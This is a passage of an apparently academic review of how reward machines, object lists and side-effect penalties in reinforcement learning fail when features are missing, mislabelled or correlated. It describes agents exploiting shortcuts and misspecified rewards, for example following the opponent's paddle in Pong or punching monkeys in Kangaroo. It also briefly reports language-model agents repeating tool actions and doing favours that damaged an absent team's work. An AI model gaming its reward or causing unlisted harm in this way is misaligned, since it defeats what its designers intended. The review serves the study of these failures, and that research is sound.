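In the methods covered so far, designers write the reward machine themselves. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024) introduced Prob-IRM, which also has to learn the machine from unreliable labels.

Noise can be severe even with good sensors. In an office of 108 squares with two coffee machines, a sensor might be right 99% of the time whether or not there is coffee. When it reports coffee, the probability that coffee is there is only about 65%, because it can give a false alarm on any of the other 106 squares.

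Prob-IRM works in a loop:

1. The agent records the probability of each proposition at each step of an episode.
2. The system turns each record into several possible exact histories, by drawing every proposition as true or false with its recorded probability.
3. A logic-learning program looks for a simple machine that accepts the successful histories and rejects the failed ones. It may ignore some examples at a cost, so one false reading doesn't force an extra rule into the machine.
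4. The agent trains with this machine. If the machine's verdicts differ too much from how episodes really end, the system learns a new one.

In the 2024 experiments, when only the sensor for the first thing the agent needed was noisy, Prob-IRM often did about as well as a hand-written reward machine. The exceptions were the noisiest version of the coffee-and-mail task and the two noisiest versions of a tour of four marked spots. When the coffee, office and decoration sensors were all noisy, the method worked reliably as long as about 75% of detections were right. At 50%, runs failed to finish within 24 hours.

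The same experiments show that rounding is sensitive to the choice of threshold. When detections were right 80% of the time, counting a proposition as true above a probability of 0.7 worked well. Raising the threshold to 0.9 made the agent reject every detection, and it learned nothing.

In 2026, Parac and colleagues replaced the method's tables of action values with neural networks, which let it work in a continuous world of moving coloured balls. The new version solved all three ball-touching tasks even when 80% of detections were right. An earlier method that ignores noise did much worse with noisy labels. At 80%, agents could learn to visit three places in order, but they did worse with four and mostly failed with five. If each detection is right 80% of the time, three in a row are all right about 51% of the time and five only 33%, so the system gets few correctly labelled examples of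 success.

Unexpectedly, when all three sensors were noisy, agents using learned machines did better than agents using the correct, hand-written one. In the correct machine, a simultaneous reading of "coffee" and "office" completes the task at once, so false readings slightly raise the system's belief that the task is over at every step. The system ends an episode when this belief reaches 50%, and the belief built up more slowly with the learned machine. A machine that is correct for perfect labels may therefore be a poor choice when labels are noisy.

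Prob-IRM also computes its agents' rewards from noisy labels. The basic reward at each step is the increase in the belief that the task is complete, minus the increase in the belief that it has failed. The method updates beliefs using independent updating, because direct prediction would need true labels. Parac and colleagues acknowledge that independent updating inflates beliefs. In their example, an agent at the coffee machine stays in place because it keeps walking into a wall, and its belief that it has coffee rises from 0.65 to 0.88 and then 0.96 without any new information.

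This had little practical effect in their experiments. One reason may be that the method assumes the agent always learns for certain whether an episode ended in success or failure, for example from a human supervisor, and uses these outcomes to replace machines that disagree with them. That assumption is reasonable for coffee delivery, where someone is waiting for the coffee, but would be less safe for a task whose results nobody can easily check.

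### Propositions that nobody listed

A learned reward machine can also leave out a proposition that matters. Parac and colleagues describe an office that the agent can enter only after visiting the coffee machine. Every successful history then includes that visit, so the simplest reward machine that fits these histories checks only whether the agent has reached the office. If someone later opened another door, this reward machine would reward the agent for arriving without coffee.

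In that case "coffee" was at least on the list, and a designer who read the machine could notice that it was missing. If the designers had never listed decorations, the coffee reward machine would give a reward of 1 for a route straight through them, even with perfect sensors for the other seven propositions. None of the three methods would help, because they estimate the machine's state, and no state of this machine indicates whether anything is broken.

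The experiments couldn't have revealed such a gap. Li and colleagues define the true reward as the machine's output on true labels, so even the oracle agent ignores whatever the propositions omit. Parac and colleagues explicitly assume that the labels preserve enough information to determine the reward, which is close to assuming the description is sufficient.

Language models now list some of the propositions. In *ARM-FM* (2025), one model writes the reward machine and the code for its labelling function, a second criticises the draft over several rounds, and a person can check the result. Adding a proposition this way takes little effort, but a model or a person still has to think of it.

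Prob-IRM's supervisor might provide a clue that a proposition is missing. If the supervisor counted broken decorations as failure, some episodes would fail even though their labels matched those of episodes still going well. No machine over the seven listed propositions could distinguish the two. But Prob-IRM has to tolerate false readings, so it may ignore examples that don't fit and could treat these failures as sensor noise.

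## Whether object-based symbols hide or expose failures

A designer who reads the reward machine for coffee delivery can see exactly what it rewards, but if "decoration" isn't among its propositions, reading it won't prompt the designer to think about broken decorations. One view of symbols such as object lists is that they make agents safer because people can read them, spot mistakes and correct them. The opposite view is that people inspect whatever somebody chose to symbolise and overlook the rest. There is evidence for both, and which matters more depends largely on whether the symbols are inputs to the policy or to the reward.

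### A Pong agent that followed the wrong paddle

The best-known evidence for the first view comes from Pong, an early video game in which two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles that move up and down. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built agents called SCoBots, which make each decision in three stages:

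1. An extractor turns the picture into a list of objects, with properties such as class, current and previous position, size and colour.
2. Fixed functions compute relations from this list, such as the distance between two objects or the speed of one.
3. An action selector chooses a move from the properties and relations. The researchers train it as a small neural network and then convert it into a decision tree, a series of simple tests that a person can follow.

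In a skiing game, for example, one branch of the tree sends the skier right if the left flag is more than 15 pixels away horizontally, which is a sensible reason to turn.

The Pong tree was less sensible. In the case the researchers examined, it chose its move from the vertical distance between the two paddles and partly ignored the ball. This worked because the computer opponent follows the ball's height with a small delay. Over 100,000 frames, Delfosse and colleagues measured a 99.6% correlation between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle. The paddle may even have been the more reliable guide, because the ball flickers on the screen.

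To test this explanation, they made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing. A Pong score is the agent's points minus the opponent's, so it runs from −21 to 21. Random play scores −20.7 in the ordinary game, and the human reference score is 14.6.

| Agent | Ordinary Pong | Opponent hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network that sees pixels | 16.4 | About as bad as random play |
| SCoBot with every object | 17.2 | About as bad as random play |
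| SCoBot without the opponent in its list | 17.5 | Still able to play |

The pixel agent had the same fault, but the usual way of inspecting such agents had not revealed it. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that influence a decision, marked the ball and both paddles, so an observer would reasonably have concluded that the agent was using all three.

*Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* suggested this problem in 2021, although Delfosse and colleagues describe it as previously unknown. Its agents trained in a custom version of Pong against a program that always tracked the ball, and they often reached 21 points and won. Against a person, or a program that tracked the ball only part of the time, they did no better than random play, and the paper suggested that they had been using the opponent's paddle as a cue.

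Changing the opponent was enough to show that something was wrong, even without symbols. The decision tree helped the researchers identify a specific suspected cause, so they knew what to hide.

### When leaving something out is the cure

The tree also made the repair easy. Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the list of objects and trained a new agent, shown in the table's last row. Agents they trained with an extra reward for keeping the paddle level with the ball did not rely on the opponent either.

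The abstraction here was in the policy. The reward was always the game's own score, which was equally correct whether the opponent was hidden or visible. The failure is therefore a case of goal misgeneralisation, like the robot that learned to avoid blue plates, rather than a case of a reward that left something out.

Leaving chips out of the kitchen robot's reward did harm, but leaving a misleading feature out of a policy's input can help, because the policy then can't rely on it. For example, removing colour from the robot's input would stop it from avoiding blue plates.

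This difference also explains why reading works better for policies than for rewards. A SCoBot can depend only on its listed objects and relations, so every shortcut it takes must involve at least one of them, and a person can check the list for suspicious entries. With a reward, the feature that causes the damage may be missing from the list.

However, pruning requires somebody to know which entries are misleading, and it can remove useful information. A Pong agent that can't see its opponent can't deliberately aim away from it. This didn't measurably hurt performance, perhaps because the opponent is so predictable, but I would not expect a driving agent to do as well without other cars in its list.

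### A skiing reward made of symbols

Delfosse and colleagues also wrote rewards over the same symbols, with less success at first. In the skiing game, the agent has to pass through gates, each marked by a pair of flags, on its way down a slope. The game gives a small penalty at every step and a large reward at the finish that depends on how many gates the agent passed. Agents find it very hard to connect that late reward with individual gates, so the researchers added a reward for moving towards the next two flags, but the agent learned to stop between them.

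Every term of this reward was readable, but the agent's behaviour still surprised the researchers who wrote it. They corrected it by adding a reward for downhill speed. They could already compute speed from the state description, so the fault was in the reward formula, not the description. With pruning and both extra rewards, the agent scored −6,530 on average, where scores nearer zero are better. The human reference score is −4,336, random play scores −17,098, and both the pixel agent and the SCoBot without this guidance scored −23,004. Symbols made the reward quick to fix, but the researchers learned that it needed fixing from the agent's behaviour.

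### Reward code written by a language model

*OCALM* (Kaufmann, Blüml et al., 2024) has a language model write the whole reward. The model receives a short description of a game and the definitions of its objects, but not the displayed score. It first writes functions for useful relations, such as whether two objects have collided, then writes a Python reward function that uses them, and finally rescales the reward to lie between −1 and 1.

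The agent trained on this reward sees only the pixels of the last four frames. People can read the reward, but the policy is an ordinary neural network, which is the reverse of a SCoBot trained on the game's score.

In Freeway, the player moves a chicken up the screen across ten lanes of traffic, and the game gives one point per crossing. At each step, the generated code does the following:

1. It picks out the chickens and the cars from the object list.
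2. It takes the leftmost chicken to be the player's, since a second chicken can appear on the right.
3. It adds 1 if that chicken has reached the top.
4. It adds 0.1 times a measure of the chicken's progress.
5. It subtracts 1 if the chicken is touching a car, however many cars it is touching.
6. It cuts off the total at −1 and 1.

Kaufmann and colleagues trained agents on such rewards in four Atari games and evaluated them by the true game score, which the agents never received. They also tried having the language model write the reward directly, without the steps for relations and rescaling.

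| Game | Full method | Simpler version |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway | Competitive with agents trained on the true score | Failed to learn |
| Seaquest | Competitive with agents trained on the true score | Failed to learn |
| Pong | Clear progress, but below agents trained on the true score | About the same as the full method |
| Skiing | Improved during training | About the same as the full method |

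The simpler version failed in Freeway because of a bug in its code, which didn't identify the player's chicken. The researchers suspect that thinking about relations first helps a language model avoid such mistakes, but they acknowledge that it doesn't guarantee this. The missing rescaling step may also explain some of the difference between the versions.

This bug was fairly easy to notice, unlike one that rewards the wrong behaviour, because the agent failed to improve even on the generated reward.

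### What a reader of the code can check

Someone who reads the Freeway code can check which objects it uses, whether each event adds or subtracts reward, and how much. They can confirm that the leftmost chicken is the correct one. They might also notice that the code sets the screen height to 160, which looks like the width, since Atari pictures are 160 pixels wide and 210 high. The agents did well anyway, but a reader could have corrected the number in seconds.

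The reward also depends on how progress is measured. If progress is the chicken's current height as a share of the screen, a chicken standing 90% of the way up earns 0.09 per step, and after twelve steps it has earned more than the bonus for a crossing. If progress is the distance covered since the last step, standing still earns nothing. A reader can find out which measure is used by reading one short function, which a neural network reward would not have.

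Reading the code can't show whether the object list is accurate. Kaufmann and colleagues took their objects from OCAtari, which supplied the game's ground truth, so their experiments didn't test perception. The code takes the leftmost chicken in the list to be the player's. If a learned detector briefly missed the player's chicken while the second one was on the screen, the code would compute the reward from the second chicken's position without any sign of an error.

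The code also doesn't show how often events occur. Kaufmann and colleagues note that a language model may lack this information, which it needs to balance the parts of a reward. A penalty of 1 per collision may be trivial or overwhelming, depending on how many collisions a learning agent has.

Finally, reading the code won't reveal a kind of object that the list leaves out, and neither will tests written over the same list.

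### Do object lists remove shortcuts?

Delfosse's team repaired the agent in one game, Pong, and already knew what to prune. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) asked more broadly whether agents with object-based input still depend on shortcuts. They built HackAtari, a set of more than 224 variations on 33 Atari games, by altering each game's memory as it runs. Most variations should make a game easier for people, or at least no harder. In one version of Pong, the opponent stands still whenever the ball is moving towards the agent.

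The agents trained only on the original games. For comparison, 128 people each practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played a variation of it for 15. People improved in 13 of the 15 games. The table compares them with two agents that use the same learning algorithm, PPO. One receives ordinary pixels and the other receives masks, which mark where the objects are and leave out the rest. Each entry gives the score before and after the change.

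| Change to the game | Pixels | Object masks | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing: player turns red | 99 → −1 | 96 → 96 | −3 → −1 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball turn red | 391 → 4 | 259 → 256 | 8 → 10 |
| Pong: opponent stands still | 18 → −15 | 19 → 12 | −15 → −12 |
| Freeway: all cars stop | 31 → 8 | 33 → 0 | 18 → 36 |
| Kangaroo: no enemies | 13,525 → 0 | 8,425 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |

Object-based input almost completely solved the problem of changed colours. This advantage depends on an extractor that still finds a boxer who has turned red, and these experiments didn't test whether a learned detector can do that.

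Every kind of object-based agent did much worse on most of the gameplay changes. SCoBots held up best of all the agents, losing 20% overall and less than 30% in 9 of the 15 games. Results also varied widely between kinds of object-based agent. When the cars in Freeway stopped, some scored 0 and another scored 41, although all had scored between 30 and 33 in the original game. Blüml and colleagues conclude that object-based input helps but isn't enough.

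The Kangaroo result probably has a different cause. The player is a mother kangaroo who should climb to her captured joey, but Delfosse and colleagues point out that punching monkeys earns more points than climbing. Agents therefore tend to stay on the bottom floor and punch. Once the monkeys are gone, an agent that has learned only to punch them can't score. The fault was in the reward, so a better description of the monkeys wouldn't have helped. When Delfosse's team added a reward for progress towards the joey, their agents completed the level far more often.

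The study's comparison with people measures how well players adapt rather than how well they play. In Pong, people improved when the opponent stood still but lost badly anyway, while a pixel agent trained with another algorithm, IMPALA, scored 6 in the same variation. The agent with masks also trained for 40 million frames and the pixel agent for 200 million, so the masks may not account for the whole difference between them.

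In *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model*, Dillies, Blüml and colleagues (2025) explain why object lists can't be expected to remove shortcuts by themselves. In Pong, the list contains both the ball and the opponent's paddle, and their heights are as strongly correlated in the list as on the screen. An agent needs to learn that the ball's movement determines where it should go and that the opponent's paddle only happens to be at a similar height, but nothing in a list of positions distinguishes the two.

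### Symbols with unintended meanings

So far, the symbols have meant what their names suggest. "Ball" referred to the ball, even when the agent ignored it. This may not hold for symbols that a system learns from data. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, Teso and Passerini, 2023) studies reasoning shortcuts, in which a system reaches correct answers through symbols with the wrong meanings.

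Take a car that must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. A neural network turns the camera image into two symbols, "red light" and "pedestrian", and a fixed rule computes the action from them. The designers train the network only on whether the car should have stopped. It could then learn the two symbols the wrong way round:

| Situation | Correct action | Intended symbols | Swapped symbols |
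|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road | Go | Neither | Neither |
| Red light only | Stop | Red light | Pedestrian |
| Pedestrian only | Stop | Pedestrian | Red light |
| Both | Stop | Both | Both |

The swapped network gives the correct action every time, so nothing in training corrects it. It is one of 27 ways to assign the symbols that get every action right, and only one of the 27 is intended. A clear road has to produce neither symbol, but each of the other three situations can produce "red light", "pedestrian" or both, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27.

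The mistake becomes dangerous when someone reuses the symbols. Suppose an ambulance on an emergency call may pass a red light but must still stop for pedestrians. With the swapped symbols, it would stop for a red light at an empty junction and drive on when a pedestrian was in the road. Anyone reading the rule would find nothing wrong with it, and the familiar names would make the error harder to suspect. Designers could swap the words back, as with "plate" and "bowl", but they have no sign that they need to.

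A reasoning shortcut is impossible if the intended meanings are the only ones that give the right answer in every training case. The car example shows several ways to get closer to this:

- **More tasks.** If the network also has to get the ambulance's actions right, only 4 of the 27 possibilities remain. In all four, "pedestrian" is correct, and "red light" can be wrong only when a pedestrian is present, which makes no difference to either rule.
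- **Labels for the symbols.** Correct labels for pedestrians alone also reduce the number to 4. Labels for both symbols, in all four situations, leave only the intended meanings.
- **Separate networks.** If one network sees only the traffic light and another sees only the road, neither can respond to the other's object. Only the intended meanings then fit all four situations.
- **Varied data.** Separate networks still fail if every red light in training comes with a pedestrian. The pedestrian is then enough to stop the car, so the first network could ignore red lights altogether.

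### Evidence from reinforcement learning

An agent could acquire a reasoning shortcut in the same way if it learned its labels from reward alone. Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for bringing both coffee and mail to the office, in either order. Swapping the two labels doesn't change the reward, so the robot could learn to label coffee as "mail" and mail as "coffee". If its owners later gave it a reward machine for delivering only mail, it would bring coffee and, judging by its own labels, conclude that it had succeeded.

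Few reinforcement learning experiments have demonstrated this directly. The SCoBots and OCALM experiments couldn't have, because OCAtari supplied the objects and their classes. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* learns to assign labels by training a classifier on correct ones. This guards against the problem, but someone has to provide the correct labels.

The closest evidence from 2025 is a mistake that Dillies and colleagues found in their own system, COMET. It is designed to infer the rules of a game from a recording of play, in this case about 8,000 steps. It first matches the objects on the screen with cells in the game's memory, then searches for simple formulas that predict how those cells change. In Pong, it correctly identified the cells for the ball's horizontal and vertical speed, but it also produced a rule in which the opponent moves at the ball's vertical speed. In fact, the opponent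 compares the ball's position with its own and moves towards the ball. The two rules agree at the vast majority of steps, and the search selected the simpler one.

The symbols had the right meanings and the rule was wrong, so this is not strictly a reasoning shortcut. But the cause is the same: more than one explanation fitted the data, and the system could not tell which was intended. The formula was readable, and Dillies and colleagues could recognise it as wrong because they knew how the opponent worked.

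One proposal is to let COMET change the game's memory and observe the result. If COMET reversed the ball's vertical speed while the ball was still well below the opponent, its formula would predict that the opponent turns round at once, but the real opponent would keep moving down. One such change could separate two rules that were almost indistinguishable over thousands of steps of ordinary play.

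## Ways to guard against features nobody listed

Reading a reward doesn't reveal a feature that nobody listed, so researchers have proposed methods that don't require designers to think of it in advance. Some make the agent cautious about unfamiliar situations or about changing things, while others get people to supply what is missing. Each method helps in some cases but still depends on some description of the world, and a feature that this description also omits can remain unprotected.

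### Treating the written reward as evidence

Designers usually write a reward with particular situations in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that an agent should treat the reward as evidence of what its designer wants, but as good evidence only about those situations.

In their example, a designer builds a robot to reach a target and prefers that it travel on dirt rather than grass. The designer never thinks of lava, and none of the training maps contain any. Any weight on lava would have produced the same behaviour on those maps, so the weight in the written reward doesn't show what the designer would want if there were lava.

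To make this exact, describe a route by its feature totals f, such as the number of dirt squares it crosses, and a reward by a list of weights w, so that the route earns w·f. Let w̃ be the written weights, and let f̃ be the average totals of a robot that optimises them in the training environment. The probability that the designer's true weights are w is then

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w·f̃) / Z(w).

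P(w) is the probability of w before anyone sees the written reward, and β measures how good the designer is at choosing rewards. Z(w) is the sum of the exponential term over all the rewards the designer could have written. The formula therefore gives higher probability to weights under which the written reward leads to better training behaviour than the alternatives would.

On maps without lava, the lava total is zero whatever the robot does, so the lava weight drops out of both the exponential term and Z(w). If the prior treats the weights as independent, the robot remains as uncertain about the lava weight as it was at the start.

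The robot also has to act on this uncertainty. Suppose each step has a reward of −1, a direct route takes 6 steps, two of them on lava, and a detour takes 10. If the robot thinks lava weights of −10, 0 and 10 are equally likely, the direct route's total reward is −26, −6 or 14. Its average is −6, which is higher than the detour's −10, so a robot that maximises average reward crosses the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead compare routes by their worst case over a sample of plausible weights. Here the robot would take the detour, because −10 is better than the direct route's worst case of −26.

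In gridworld tests, this kind of cautious robot entered lava substantially less often than one that took the written reward literally. The method also helped when two sensors' readings had always matched in training but conflicted on lava, which one sensor read as the target and the other as grass. The cautious robot went to a target that both sensors identified.

### When new terrain triggers no feature

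Those tests gave the robot convenient indicators. In a harder version, the robot received 50 raw measurements per square and had no indicator for lava. When the designer's reward used the raw measurements directly, the method worked almost as well as before. Lava produced unusual measurements, and training had not determined how to value them.

It did much worse when the reward used the output of a classifier whose only classes were dirt, grass and target. The classifier had to put lava in one of these classes, and it sometimes labeled lava as "target".

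If lava switches on none of the indicator features, a linear reward gives a lava square exactly 0 whatever the weights are, so the robot is certain of the square's reward and has no reason to be cautious. The planning method that did best in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' comparison can partly avoid this, because it compares each square's features with the average seen in training. A square with no features differs from that average, and some plausible weights make it look much worse than ordinary ground.

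But if lava has the same features as dirt, every reward over those features gives the two the same value, so a robot can't distinguish them by being uncertain about the weights or by planning cautiously. The same is true of the kitchen robot's chipped and intact plates. Inverse reward design therefore helps with features that the designer forgot to value, provided the robot can detect them.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, add that the method assumes the written reward is correct in the training environment. If the robot had chipped plates throughout training and the designers had kept the reward anyway, the method would treat the chips as evidence that the designers didn't mind them. Caution also has a drawback, since a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will avoid a pot of gold as well as lava. Hadfield-Menell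 and colleagues suggest using the robot's uncertainty to ask the designer questions.

More recent theory also treats the true reward as uncertain. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) attributes this uncertainty to a lack of time. People could specify their preferences if they had long enough, but at the start they don't know which specification is right. This is a reasonable model of a hurried designer, but it is less helpful for one who could spend a year refining a reward over the detector's list without ever looking at a plate.

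### Finding blind spots with limited help

Another approach is to ask people where an agent goes wrong and use their answers to predict where else it will. In *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2018) consider an agent that learns in a simulator and then acts in the real world. Several real states can look like the same simulator state. For example, a driving simulator without ambulances describes a road the same way whether or not an ambulance is on it. A simulator state is a blind spot if the action the agent chooses there would be unacceptable in at least one of the real states that look like it.

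The agent gets a limited number of labels from an oracle, a person or program that sees the real state. One "unacceptable" label proves that an abstract state is a blind spot, but the state can still be one however many "acceptable" labels it gets. If 10% of the real states behind an abstract state are dangerous, ten random labels will all be "acceptable" about 35% of the time.

Labels from demonstrations have a further problem. An expert may act differently from the agent when both actions are fine, so a difference doesn't always indicate an error. The method therefore works in stages:

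1. It collects labels and estimates how often each type is misleading.
2. It combines the labels for each state into a best guess, with a confidence level.
3. It trains a classifier on these guesses to predict blind spots among states that nobody has labelled.
4. When the agent reaches a predicted blind spot, it asks the oracle what to do.

One test used a version of the game FlappyBird, in which a bird flies between pipes. The bird should fly low near copper pipes and high near steel ones, but the agent can't see what the pipes are made of. It loses 100 points for flying high near certain copper pipes. The table gives the results with an oracle that objected only to serious mistakes.

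| How the agent learned when to ask | Reward | Share of steps on which it asked |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | −316 | 0% |
| Expert demonstrations | −186 | 23% |
| Demonstrations, with the oracle reviewing each difference | −373 | 5% |
| Corrections while the agent plays | −125 | 14% |
| Always asks | 13 | 100% |

Corrections closed 58% of the gap between never asking the oracle for help and always asking, with the agent getting help on about one step in seven. That is a good result for the amount of help used, but the agent still made many serious mistakes.

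Asking the oracle to review the demonstrations gave worse results than not asking it at all. The expert flew low from the start, where the agent's different choice was still harmless, so the oracle marked those states as safe. The demonstrations never reached the dangerous states the agent would fly into later. Corrections work better here because they come from states the agent visits.

These blind spots are in the policy's description, but designers could use the same method on a reward. A cook could mark episodes where the reward was too high, and a classifier could learn which feature lists tend to accompany these errors.

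This works only if the errors correlate with something in the list, which Ramakrishnan and colleagues explicitly assume. An ambulance may be recognisable by its size or colour even if the agent has no category for it. In the kitchen, speed would help predict chips from rushing, but not chips from short drops.

In the 2021 study of people who confused salt with sugar, Ramakrishnan and colleagues tried to identify the missing features from each participant's actions. They recovered the exact pair of unrecognised ingredients about 30% of the time, against 0.2% by chance. That is impressive given that most of the participants' errors had other causes, but the observer already had the complete list of candidate features.

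*AgentAbstain* (2026) tests whether language-model agents that book travel or manage files recognise when they shouldn't act, including when the reason emerges partway through a task. An agent can stop for a reason that nobody listed in advance, but only if its tools return enough information for it to notice.

### Penalising change in general

A designer who can't list everything a robot might damage could instead penalise unnecessary changes of any kind. Krakovna and colleagues subtract a penalty from the reward at each step. Let s be the current state and s′ the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. Let R(x; y) measure how easily the agent can get from x to y, from 0 for impossible to 1. The relative reachability penalty is the average loss of access over all states y:

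d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0).

Suppose the kitchen contains ten plates, and the description records whether each is chipped. The robot can chip plates but can't mend them. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and the robot can reach all of them while no plate is chipped. Chipping one plate puts half of the combinations out of reach, for a penalty of 0.5, and chipping a second raises the penalty to 0.75.

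Relative reachability improved on an older penalty that depended only on whether the agent could still return to the comparison state. With the older penalty, the first chip incurs the maximum of 1 and the other nine add nothing. In the gridworld where an agent can push a box into a corner, Krakovna and colleagues found that the older penalty failed completely, while relative reachability led to near-optimal behaviour.

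The comparison state matters too. The table shows whether a version of relative reachability that also penalises delays in reaching states produced the desired behaviour in three gridworlds. In the first, the agent should leave a customer's sushi on a conveyor belt. In the second, it should take a vase off a belt before the vase falls and breaks.

| Compare the current state with | Sushi | Vase | Box |
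|---|---|---|---|
| The starting state | No | Yes | Yes |
| What would have happened if the agent had never acted | Yes | No | Yes |
| What would have happened if it had skipped its last action | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Penalizing differences from the starting state gives the agent a reason to stop the customer eating the sushi, since eating it is irreversible. Penalizing differences from what would have happened if the agent had never acted gives it a reason to put the vase back on the belt after collecting the reward, since the vase would have broken without the agent. Comparing instead with what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its last action avoids both problems but can miss other damage. For example, if a car will crash when its driver does nothing, spilling coffee in it changes little by comparison and is not penalized.

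### What a change penalty can protect

If the program uses the detector's list instead, it calculates that the same descriptions are reachable from an intact plate and a chipped one, so the penalty for chipping is zero. A general penalty on change therefore covers only changes in the variables it uses.

Relative reachability in its exact form is also practical only for very small worlds, because it compares every pair of states. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, use a related method called attainable utility preservation. It chooses some auxiliary rewards, which need not have anything to do with the task, and penalises any action that changes how much of them the agent could earn. If Qᵢ(s, a) is the most the agent could earn of auxiliary reward i after action a, and ∅ means doing nothing, the agent receives

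R(s, a) − (λ/n) Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

where n is the number of auxiliary rewards and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The idea is that breaking things usually affects many goals at once, probably including the designer's.

Earlier tests used several auxiliary rewards in tiny worlds. Turner and colleagues used only one, in SafeLife, a game with billions of states in which coloured cells live and die according to simple rules. A network compressed the screen into a single number, which served as the auxiliary reward. The task reward ignored patterns of green cells, and the researchers measured how much the agent disturbed them.

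| Task | Damage to green cells, relative to no penalty | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build grey patterns (easy version) | 28% | Higher |
| Build grey patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build grey patterns while yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

These are strong results for a penalty that nobody designed around green cells, but the protection is uneven. Increasing λ too far made the agent stop moving.

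The auxiliary reward came from a shrunken grayscale image of the screen, so it depended only on differences that remained after shrinking. A kitchen version would need images in which a chip was large enough to affect the reward.

Attainable utility can still protect an unlisted feature if that feature affects listed ones later. Suppose chipped plates tend to shatter in the dishwasher. If the robot predicts this, the penalty will discourage it from chipping a plate today, because the chip reduces the number of dishes it can rack tomorrow. The penalty won't discourage a chip that only cuts someone's lip, because that doesn't change how many dishes the robot can rack.

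*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) removes two practical obstacles. It replaces the auxiliary rewards with any set of evaluators that can score an action, such as small language models, and penalises actions whose scores differ from those of a safe default. It also adjusts λ automatically, raising it after a harmful outcome and lowering it otherwise. Overman and Bayati prove that this keeps the long-run rate of harm at or below a chosen target, which the older method couldn't guarantee with a fixed λ.

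The proof requires every action other than the default to change at least one evaluator's score. If all the evaluators read the detector's list and score chipping a plate the same as leaving it alone, the penalty is zero no matter how large λ is. The program also needs to observe the harm. If nobody reports the chips, it will treat each step as safe and keep lowering λ while the damage continues.

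Hidden effects are common when language models act through software tools. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) cites work on agents that request a change to stored data when an earlier attempt is still in progress or the same request has arrived twice. Leading agents repeated the change in 56–74% of such episodes. A penalty computed from the tool's replies can't prevent this if the replies don't show whether the first request succeeded.

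Designers can also penalise a side effect that the reward leaves out, but only once they know about it. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), language-model agents did each other favours that sometimes damaged the work of an absent team. An explicit penalty for this damage reduced the share of risky favours that caused harm from 43.9% to 24.1%. It also reduced the share of requests that agents granted from 77.5% to 70.5%, so some of the reduction in harm came from agents helping less.

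### Asking people for the missing feature

In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020) let a robot detect that its description of the state is inadequate and ask for help. In their main example, a robot arm carries coffee over a laptop, and a person pushes the arm away. The robot's reward has no feature for distance from the laptop.

The robot first checks whether any weights on its existing features could explain a person's push. It assumes that people choose a correction with probability proportional to exp(β × reward), where a low β means that the correction looks almost random. If β is low even for the weights that best fit the push, the robot concludes that a feature is probably missing.

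The robot then asks the person for "feature traces". The person moves the arm from directly above the laptop to a safe distance, and repeats this from a few heights and in different directions. The feature should decrease along each trace, so 20 recorded positions give 190 ordered pairs. A neural network learns a function that respects this order, and the robot adds the function to its reward and reinterprets the original push. In experiments with a physical arm and a simulated user study, the resulting rewards generalised better and needed less human input than rewards learned directly from the raw state.

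*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), a follow-up, extends the method to robots that start with no features. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues found that teaching features one at a time usually worked better than learning everything from demonstrations, but the advantage was less clear when novices did the teaching in simulation.

In the kitchen, a cook might hold back the robot's arm whenever it rushed. No positive reward per dish would explain this, so the robot could ask what it was missing. But this works only if someone sees the problem and the robot's raw data contains the feature they want to teach. Bobu and colleagues' arm received only the positions of its joints and nearby objects and the orientation of its hand, so nobody could have taught it about chips.

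Some newer systems automate part of the search. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes work that searches over both the reward and what the policy observes. Such a search keeps an extra observation if it improves the score used to compare candidates, so it won't favor observing chips if the score ignores them.

### Do people and machines divide the world in the same way?

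Correcting a robot works best if it interprets the correction using the concepts the person had in mind. Rane, Ho and colleagues (2023) argue in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* that an AI should work out people's concepts before, or together with, their values. Suppose a cook carries plates the long way round because they haven't noticed a new door. A robot that assumes the cook knows about the door may conclude that they prefer the longer route. Rane and colleagues show that such mistakes can be systematic, and that inferring concepts and values together reduces them.

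The method helps when the person's description is simpler than the robot's, or at least different from it in a way the robot can represent. It can't recover a concept outside the set of descriptions the robot considers.

John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is more optimistic. It holds that the details of most physical systems affect distant things only through a small summary, and that people and many kinds of AI will learn roughly the same summaries. If so, a network trained to predict the world might already contain a concept close to "chipped plate", and designers would only have to find it.

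There is some evidence for convergence. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) found that as vision and language models become more capable, they increasingly agree about which things are similar. But two models can agree on most comparisons and still differ about the rare one that matters for a reward. Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) reviewed Wentworth's programme in detail and concluded that its theorems did not yet support several of its main claims and that it needed more experiments.

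People also sometimes value things that have little effect elsewhere. A small chip in a plate barely changes what happens in the rest of the building, so a summary of the plate's distant effects could easily leave the chip out. Even if a network represents chips, designers can't connect the reward to them without knowing that chips matter.

### The costs of a richer description

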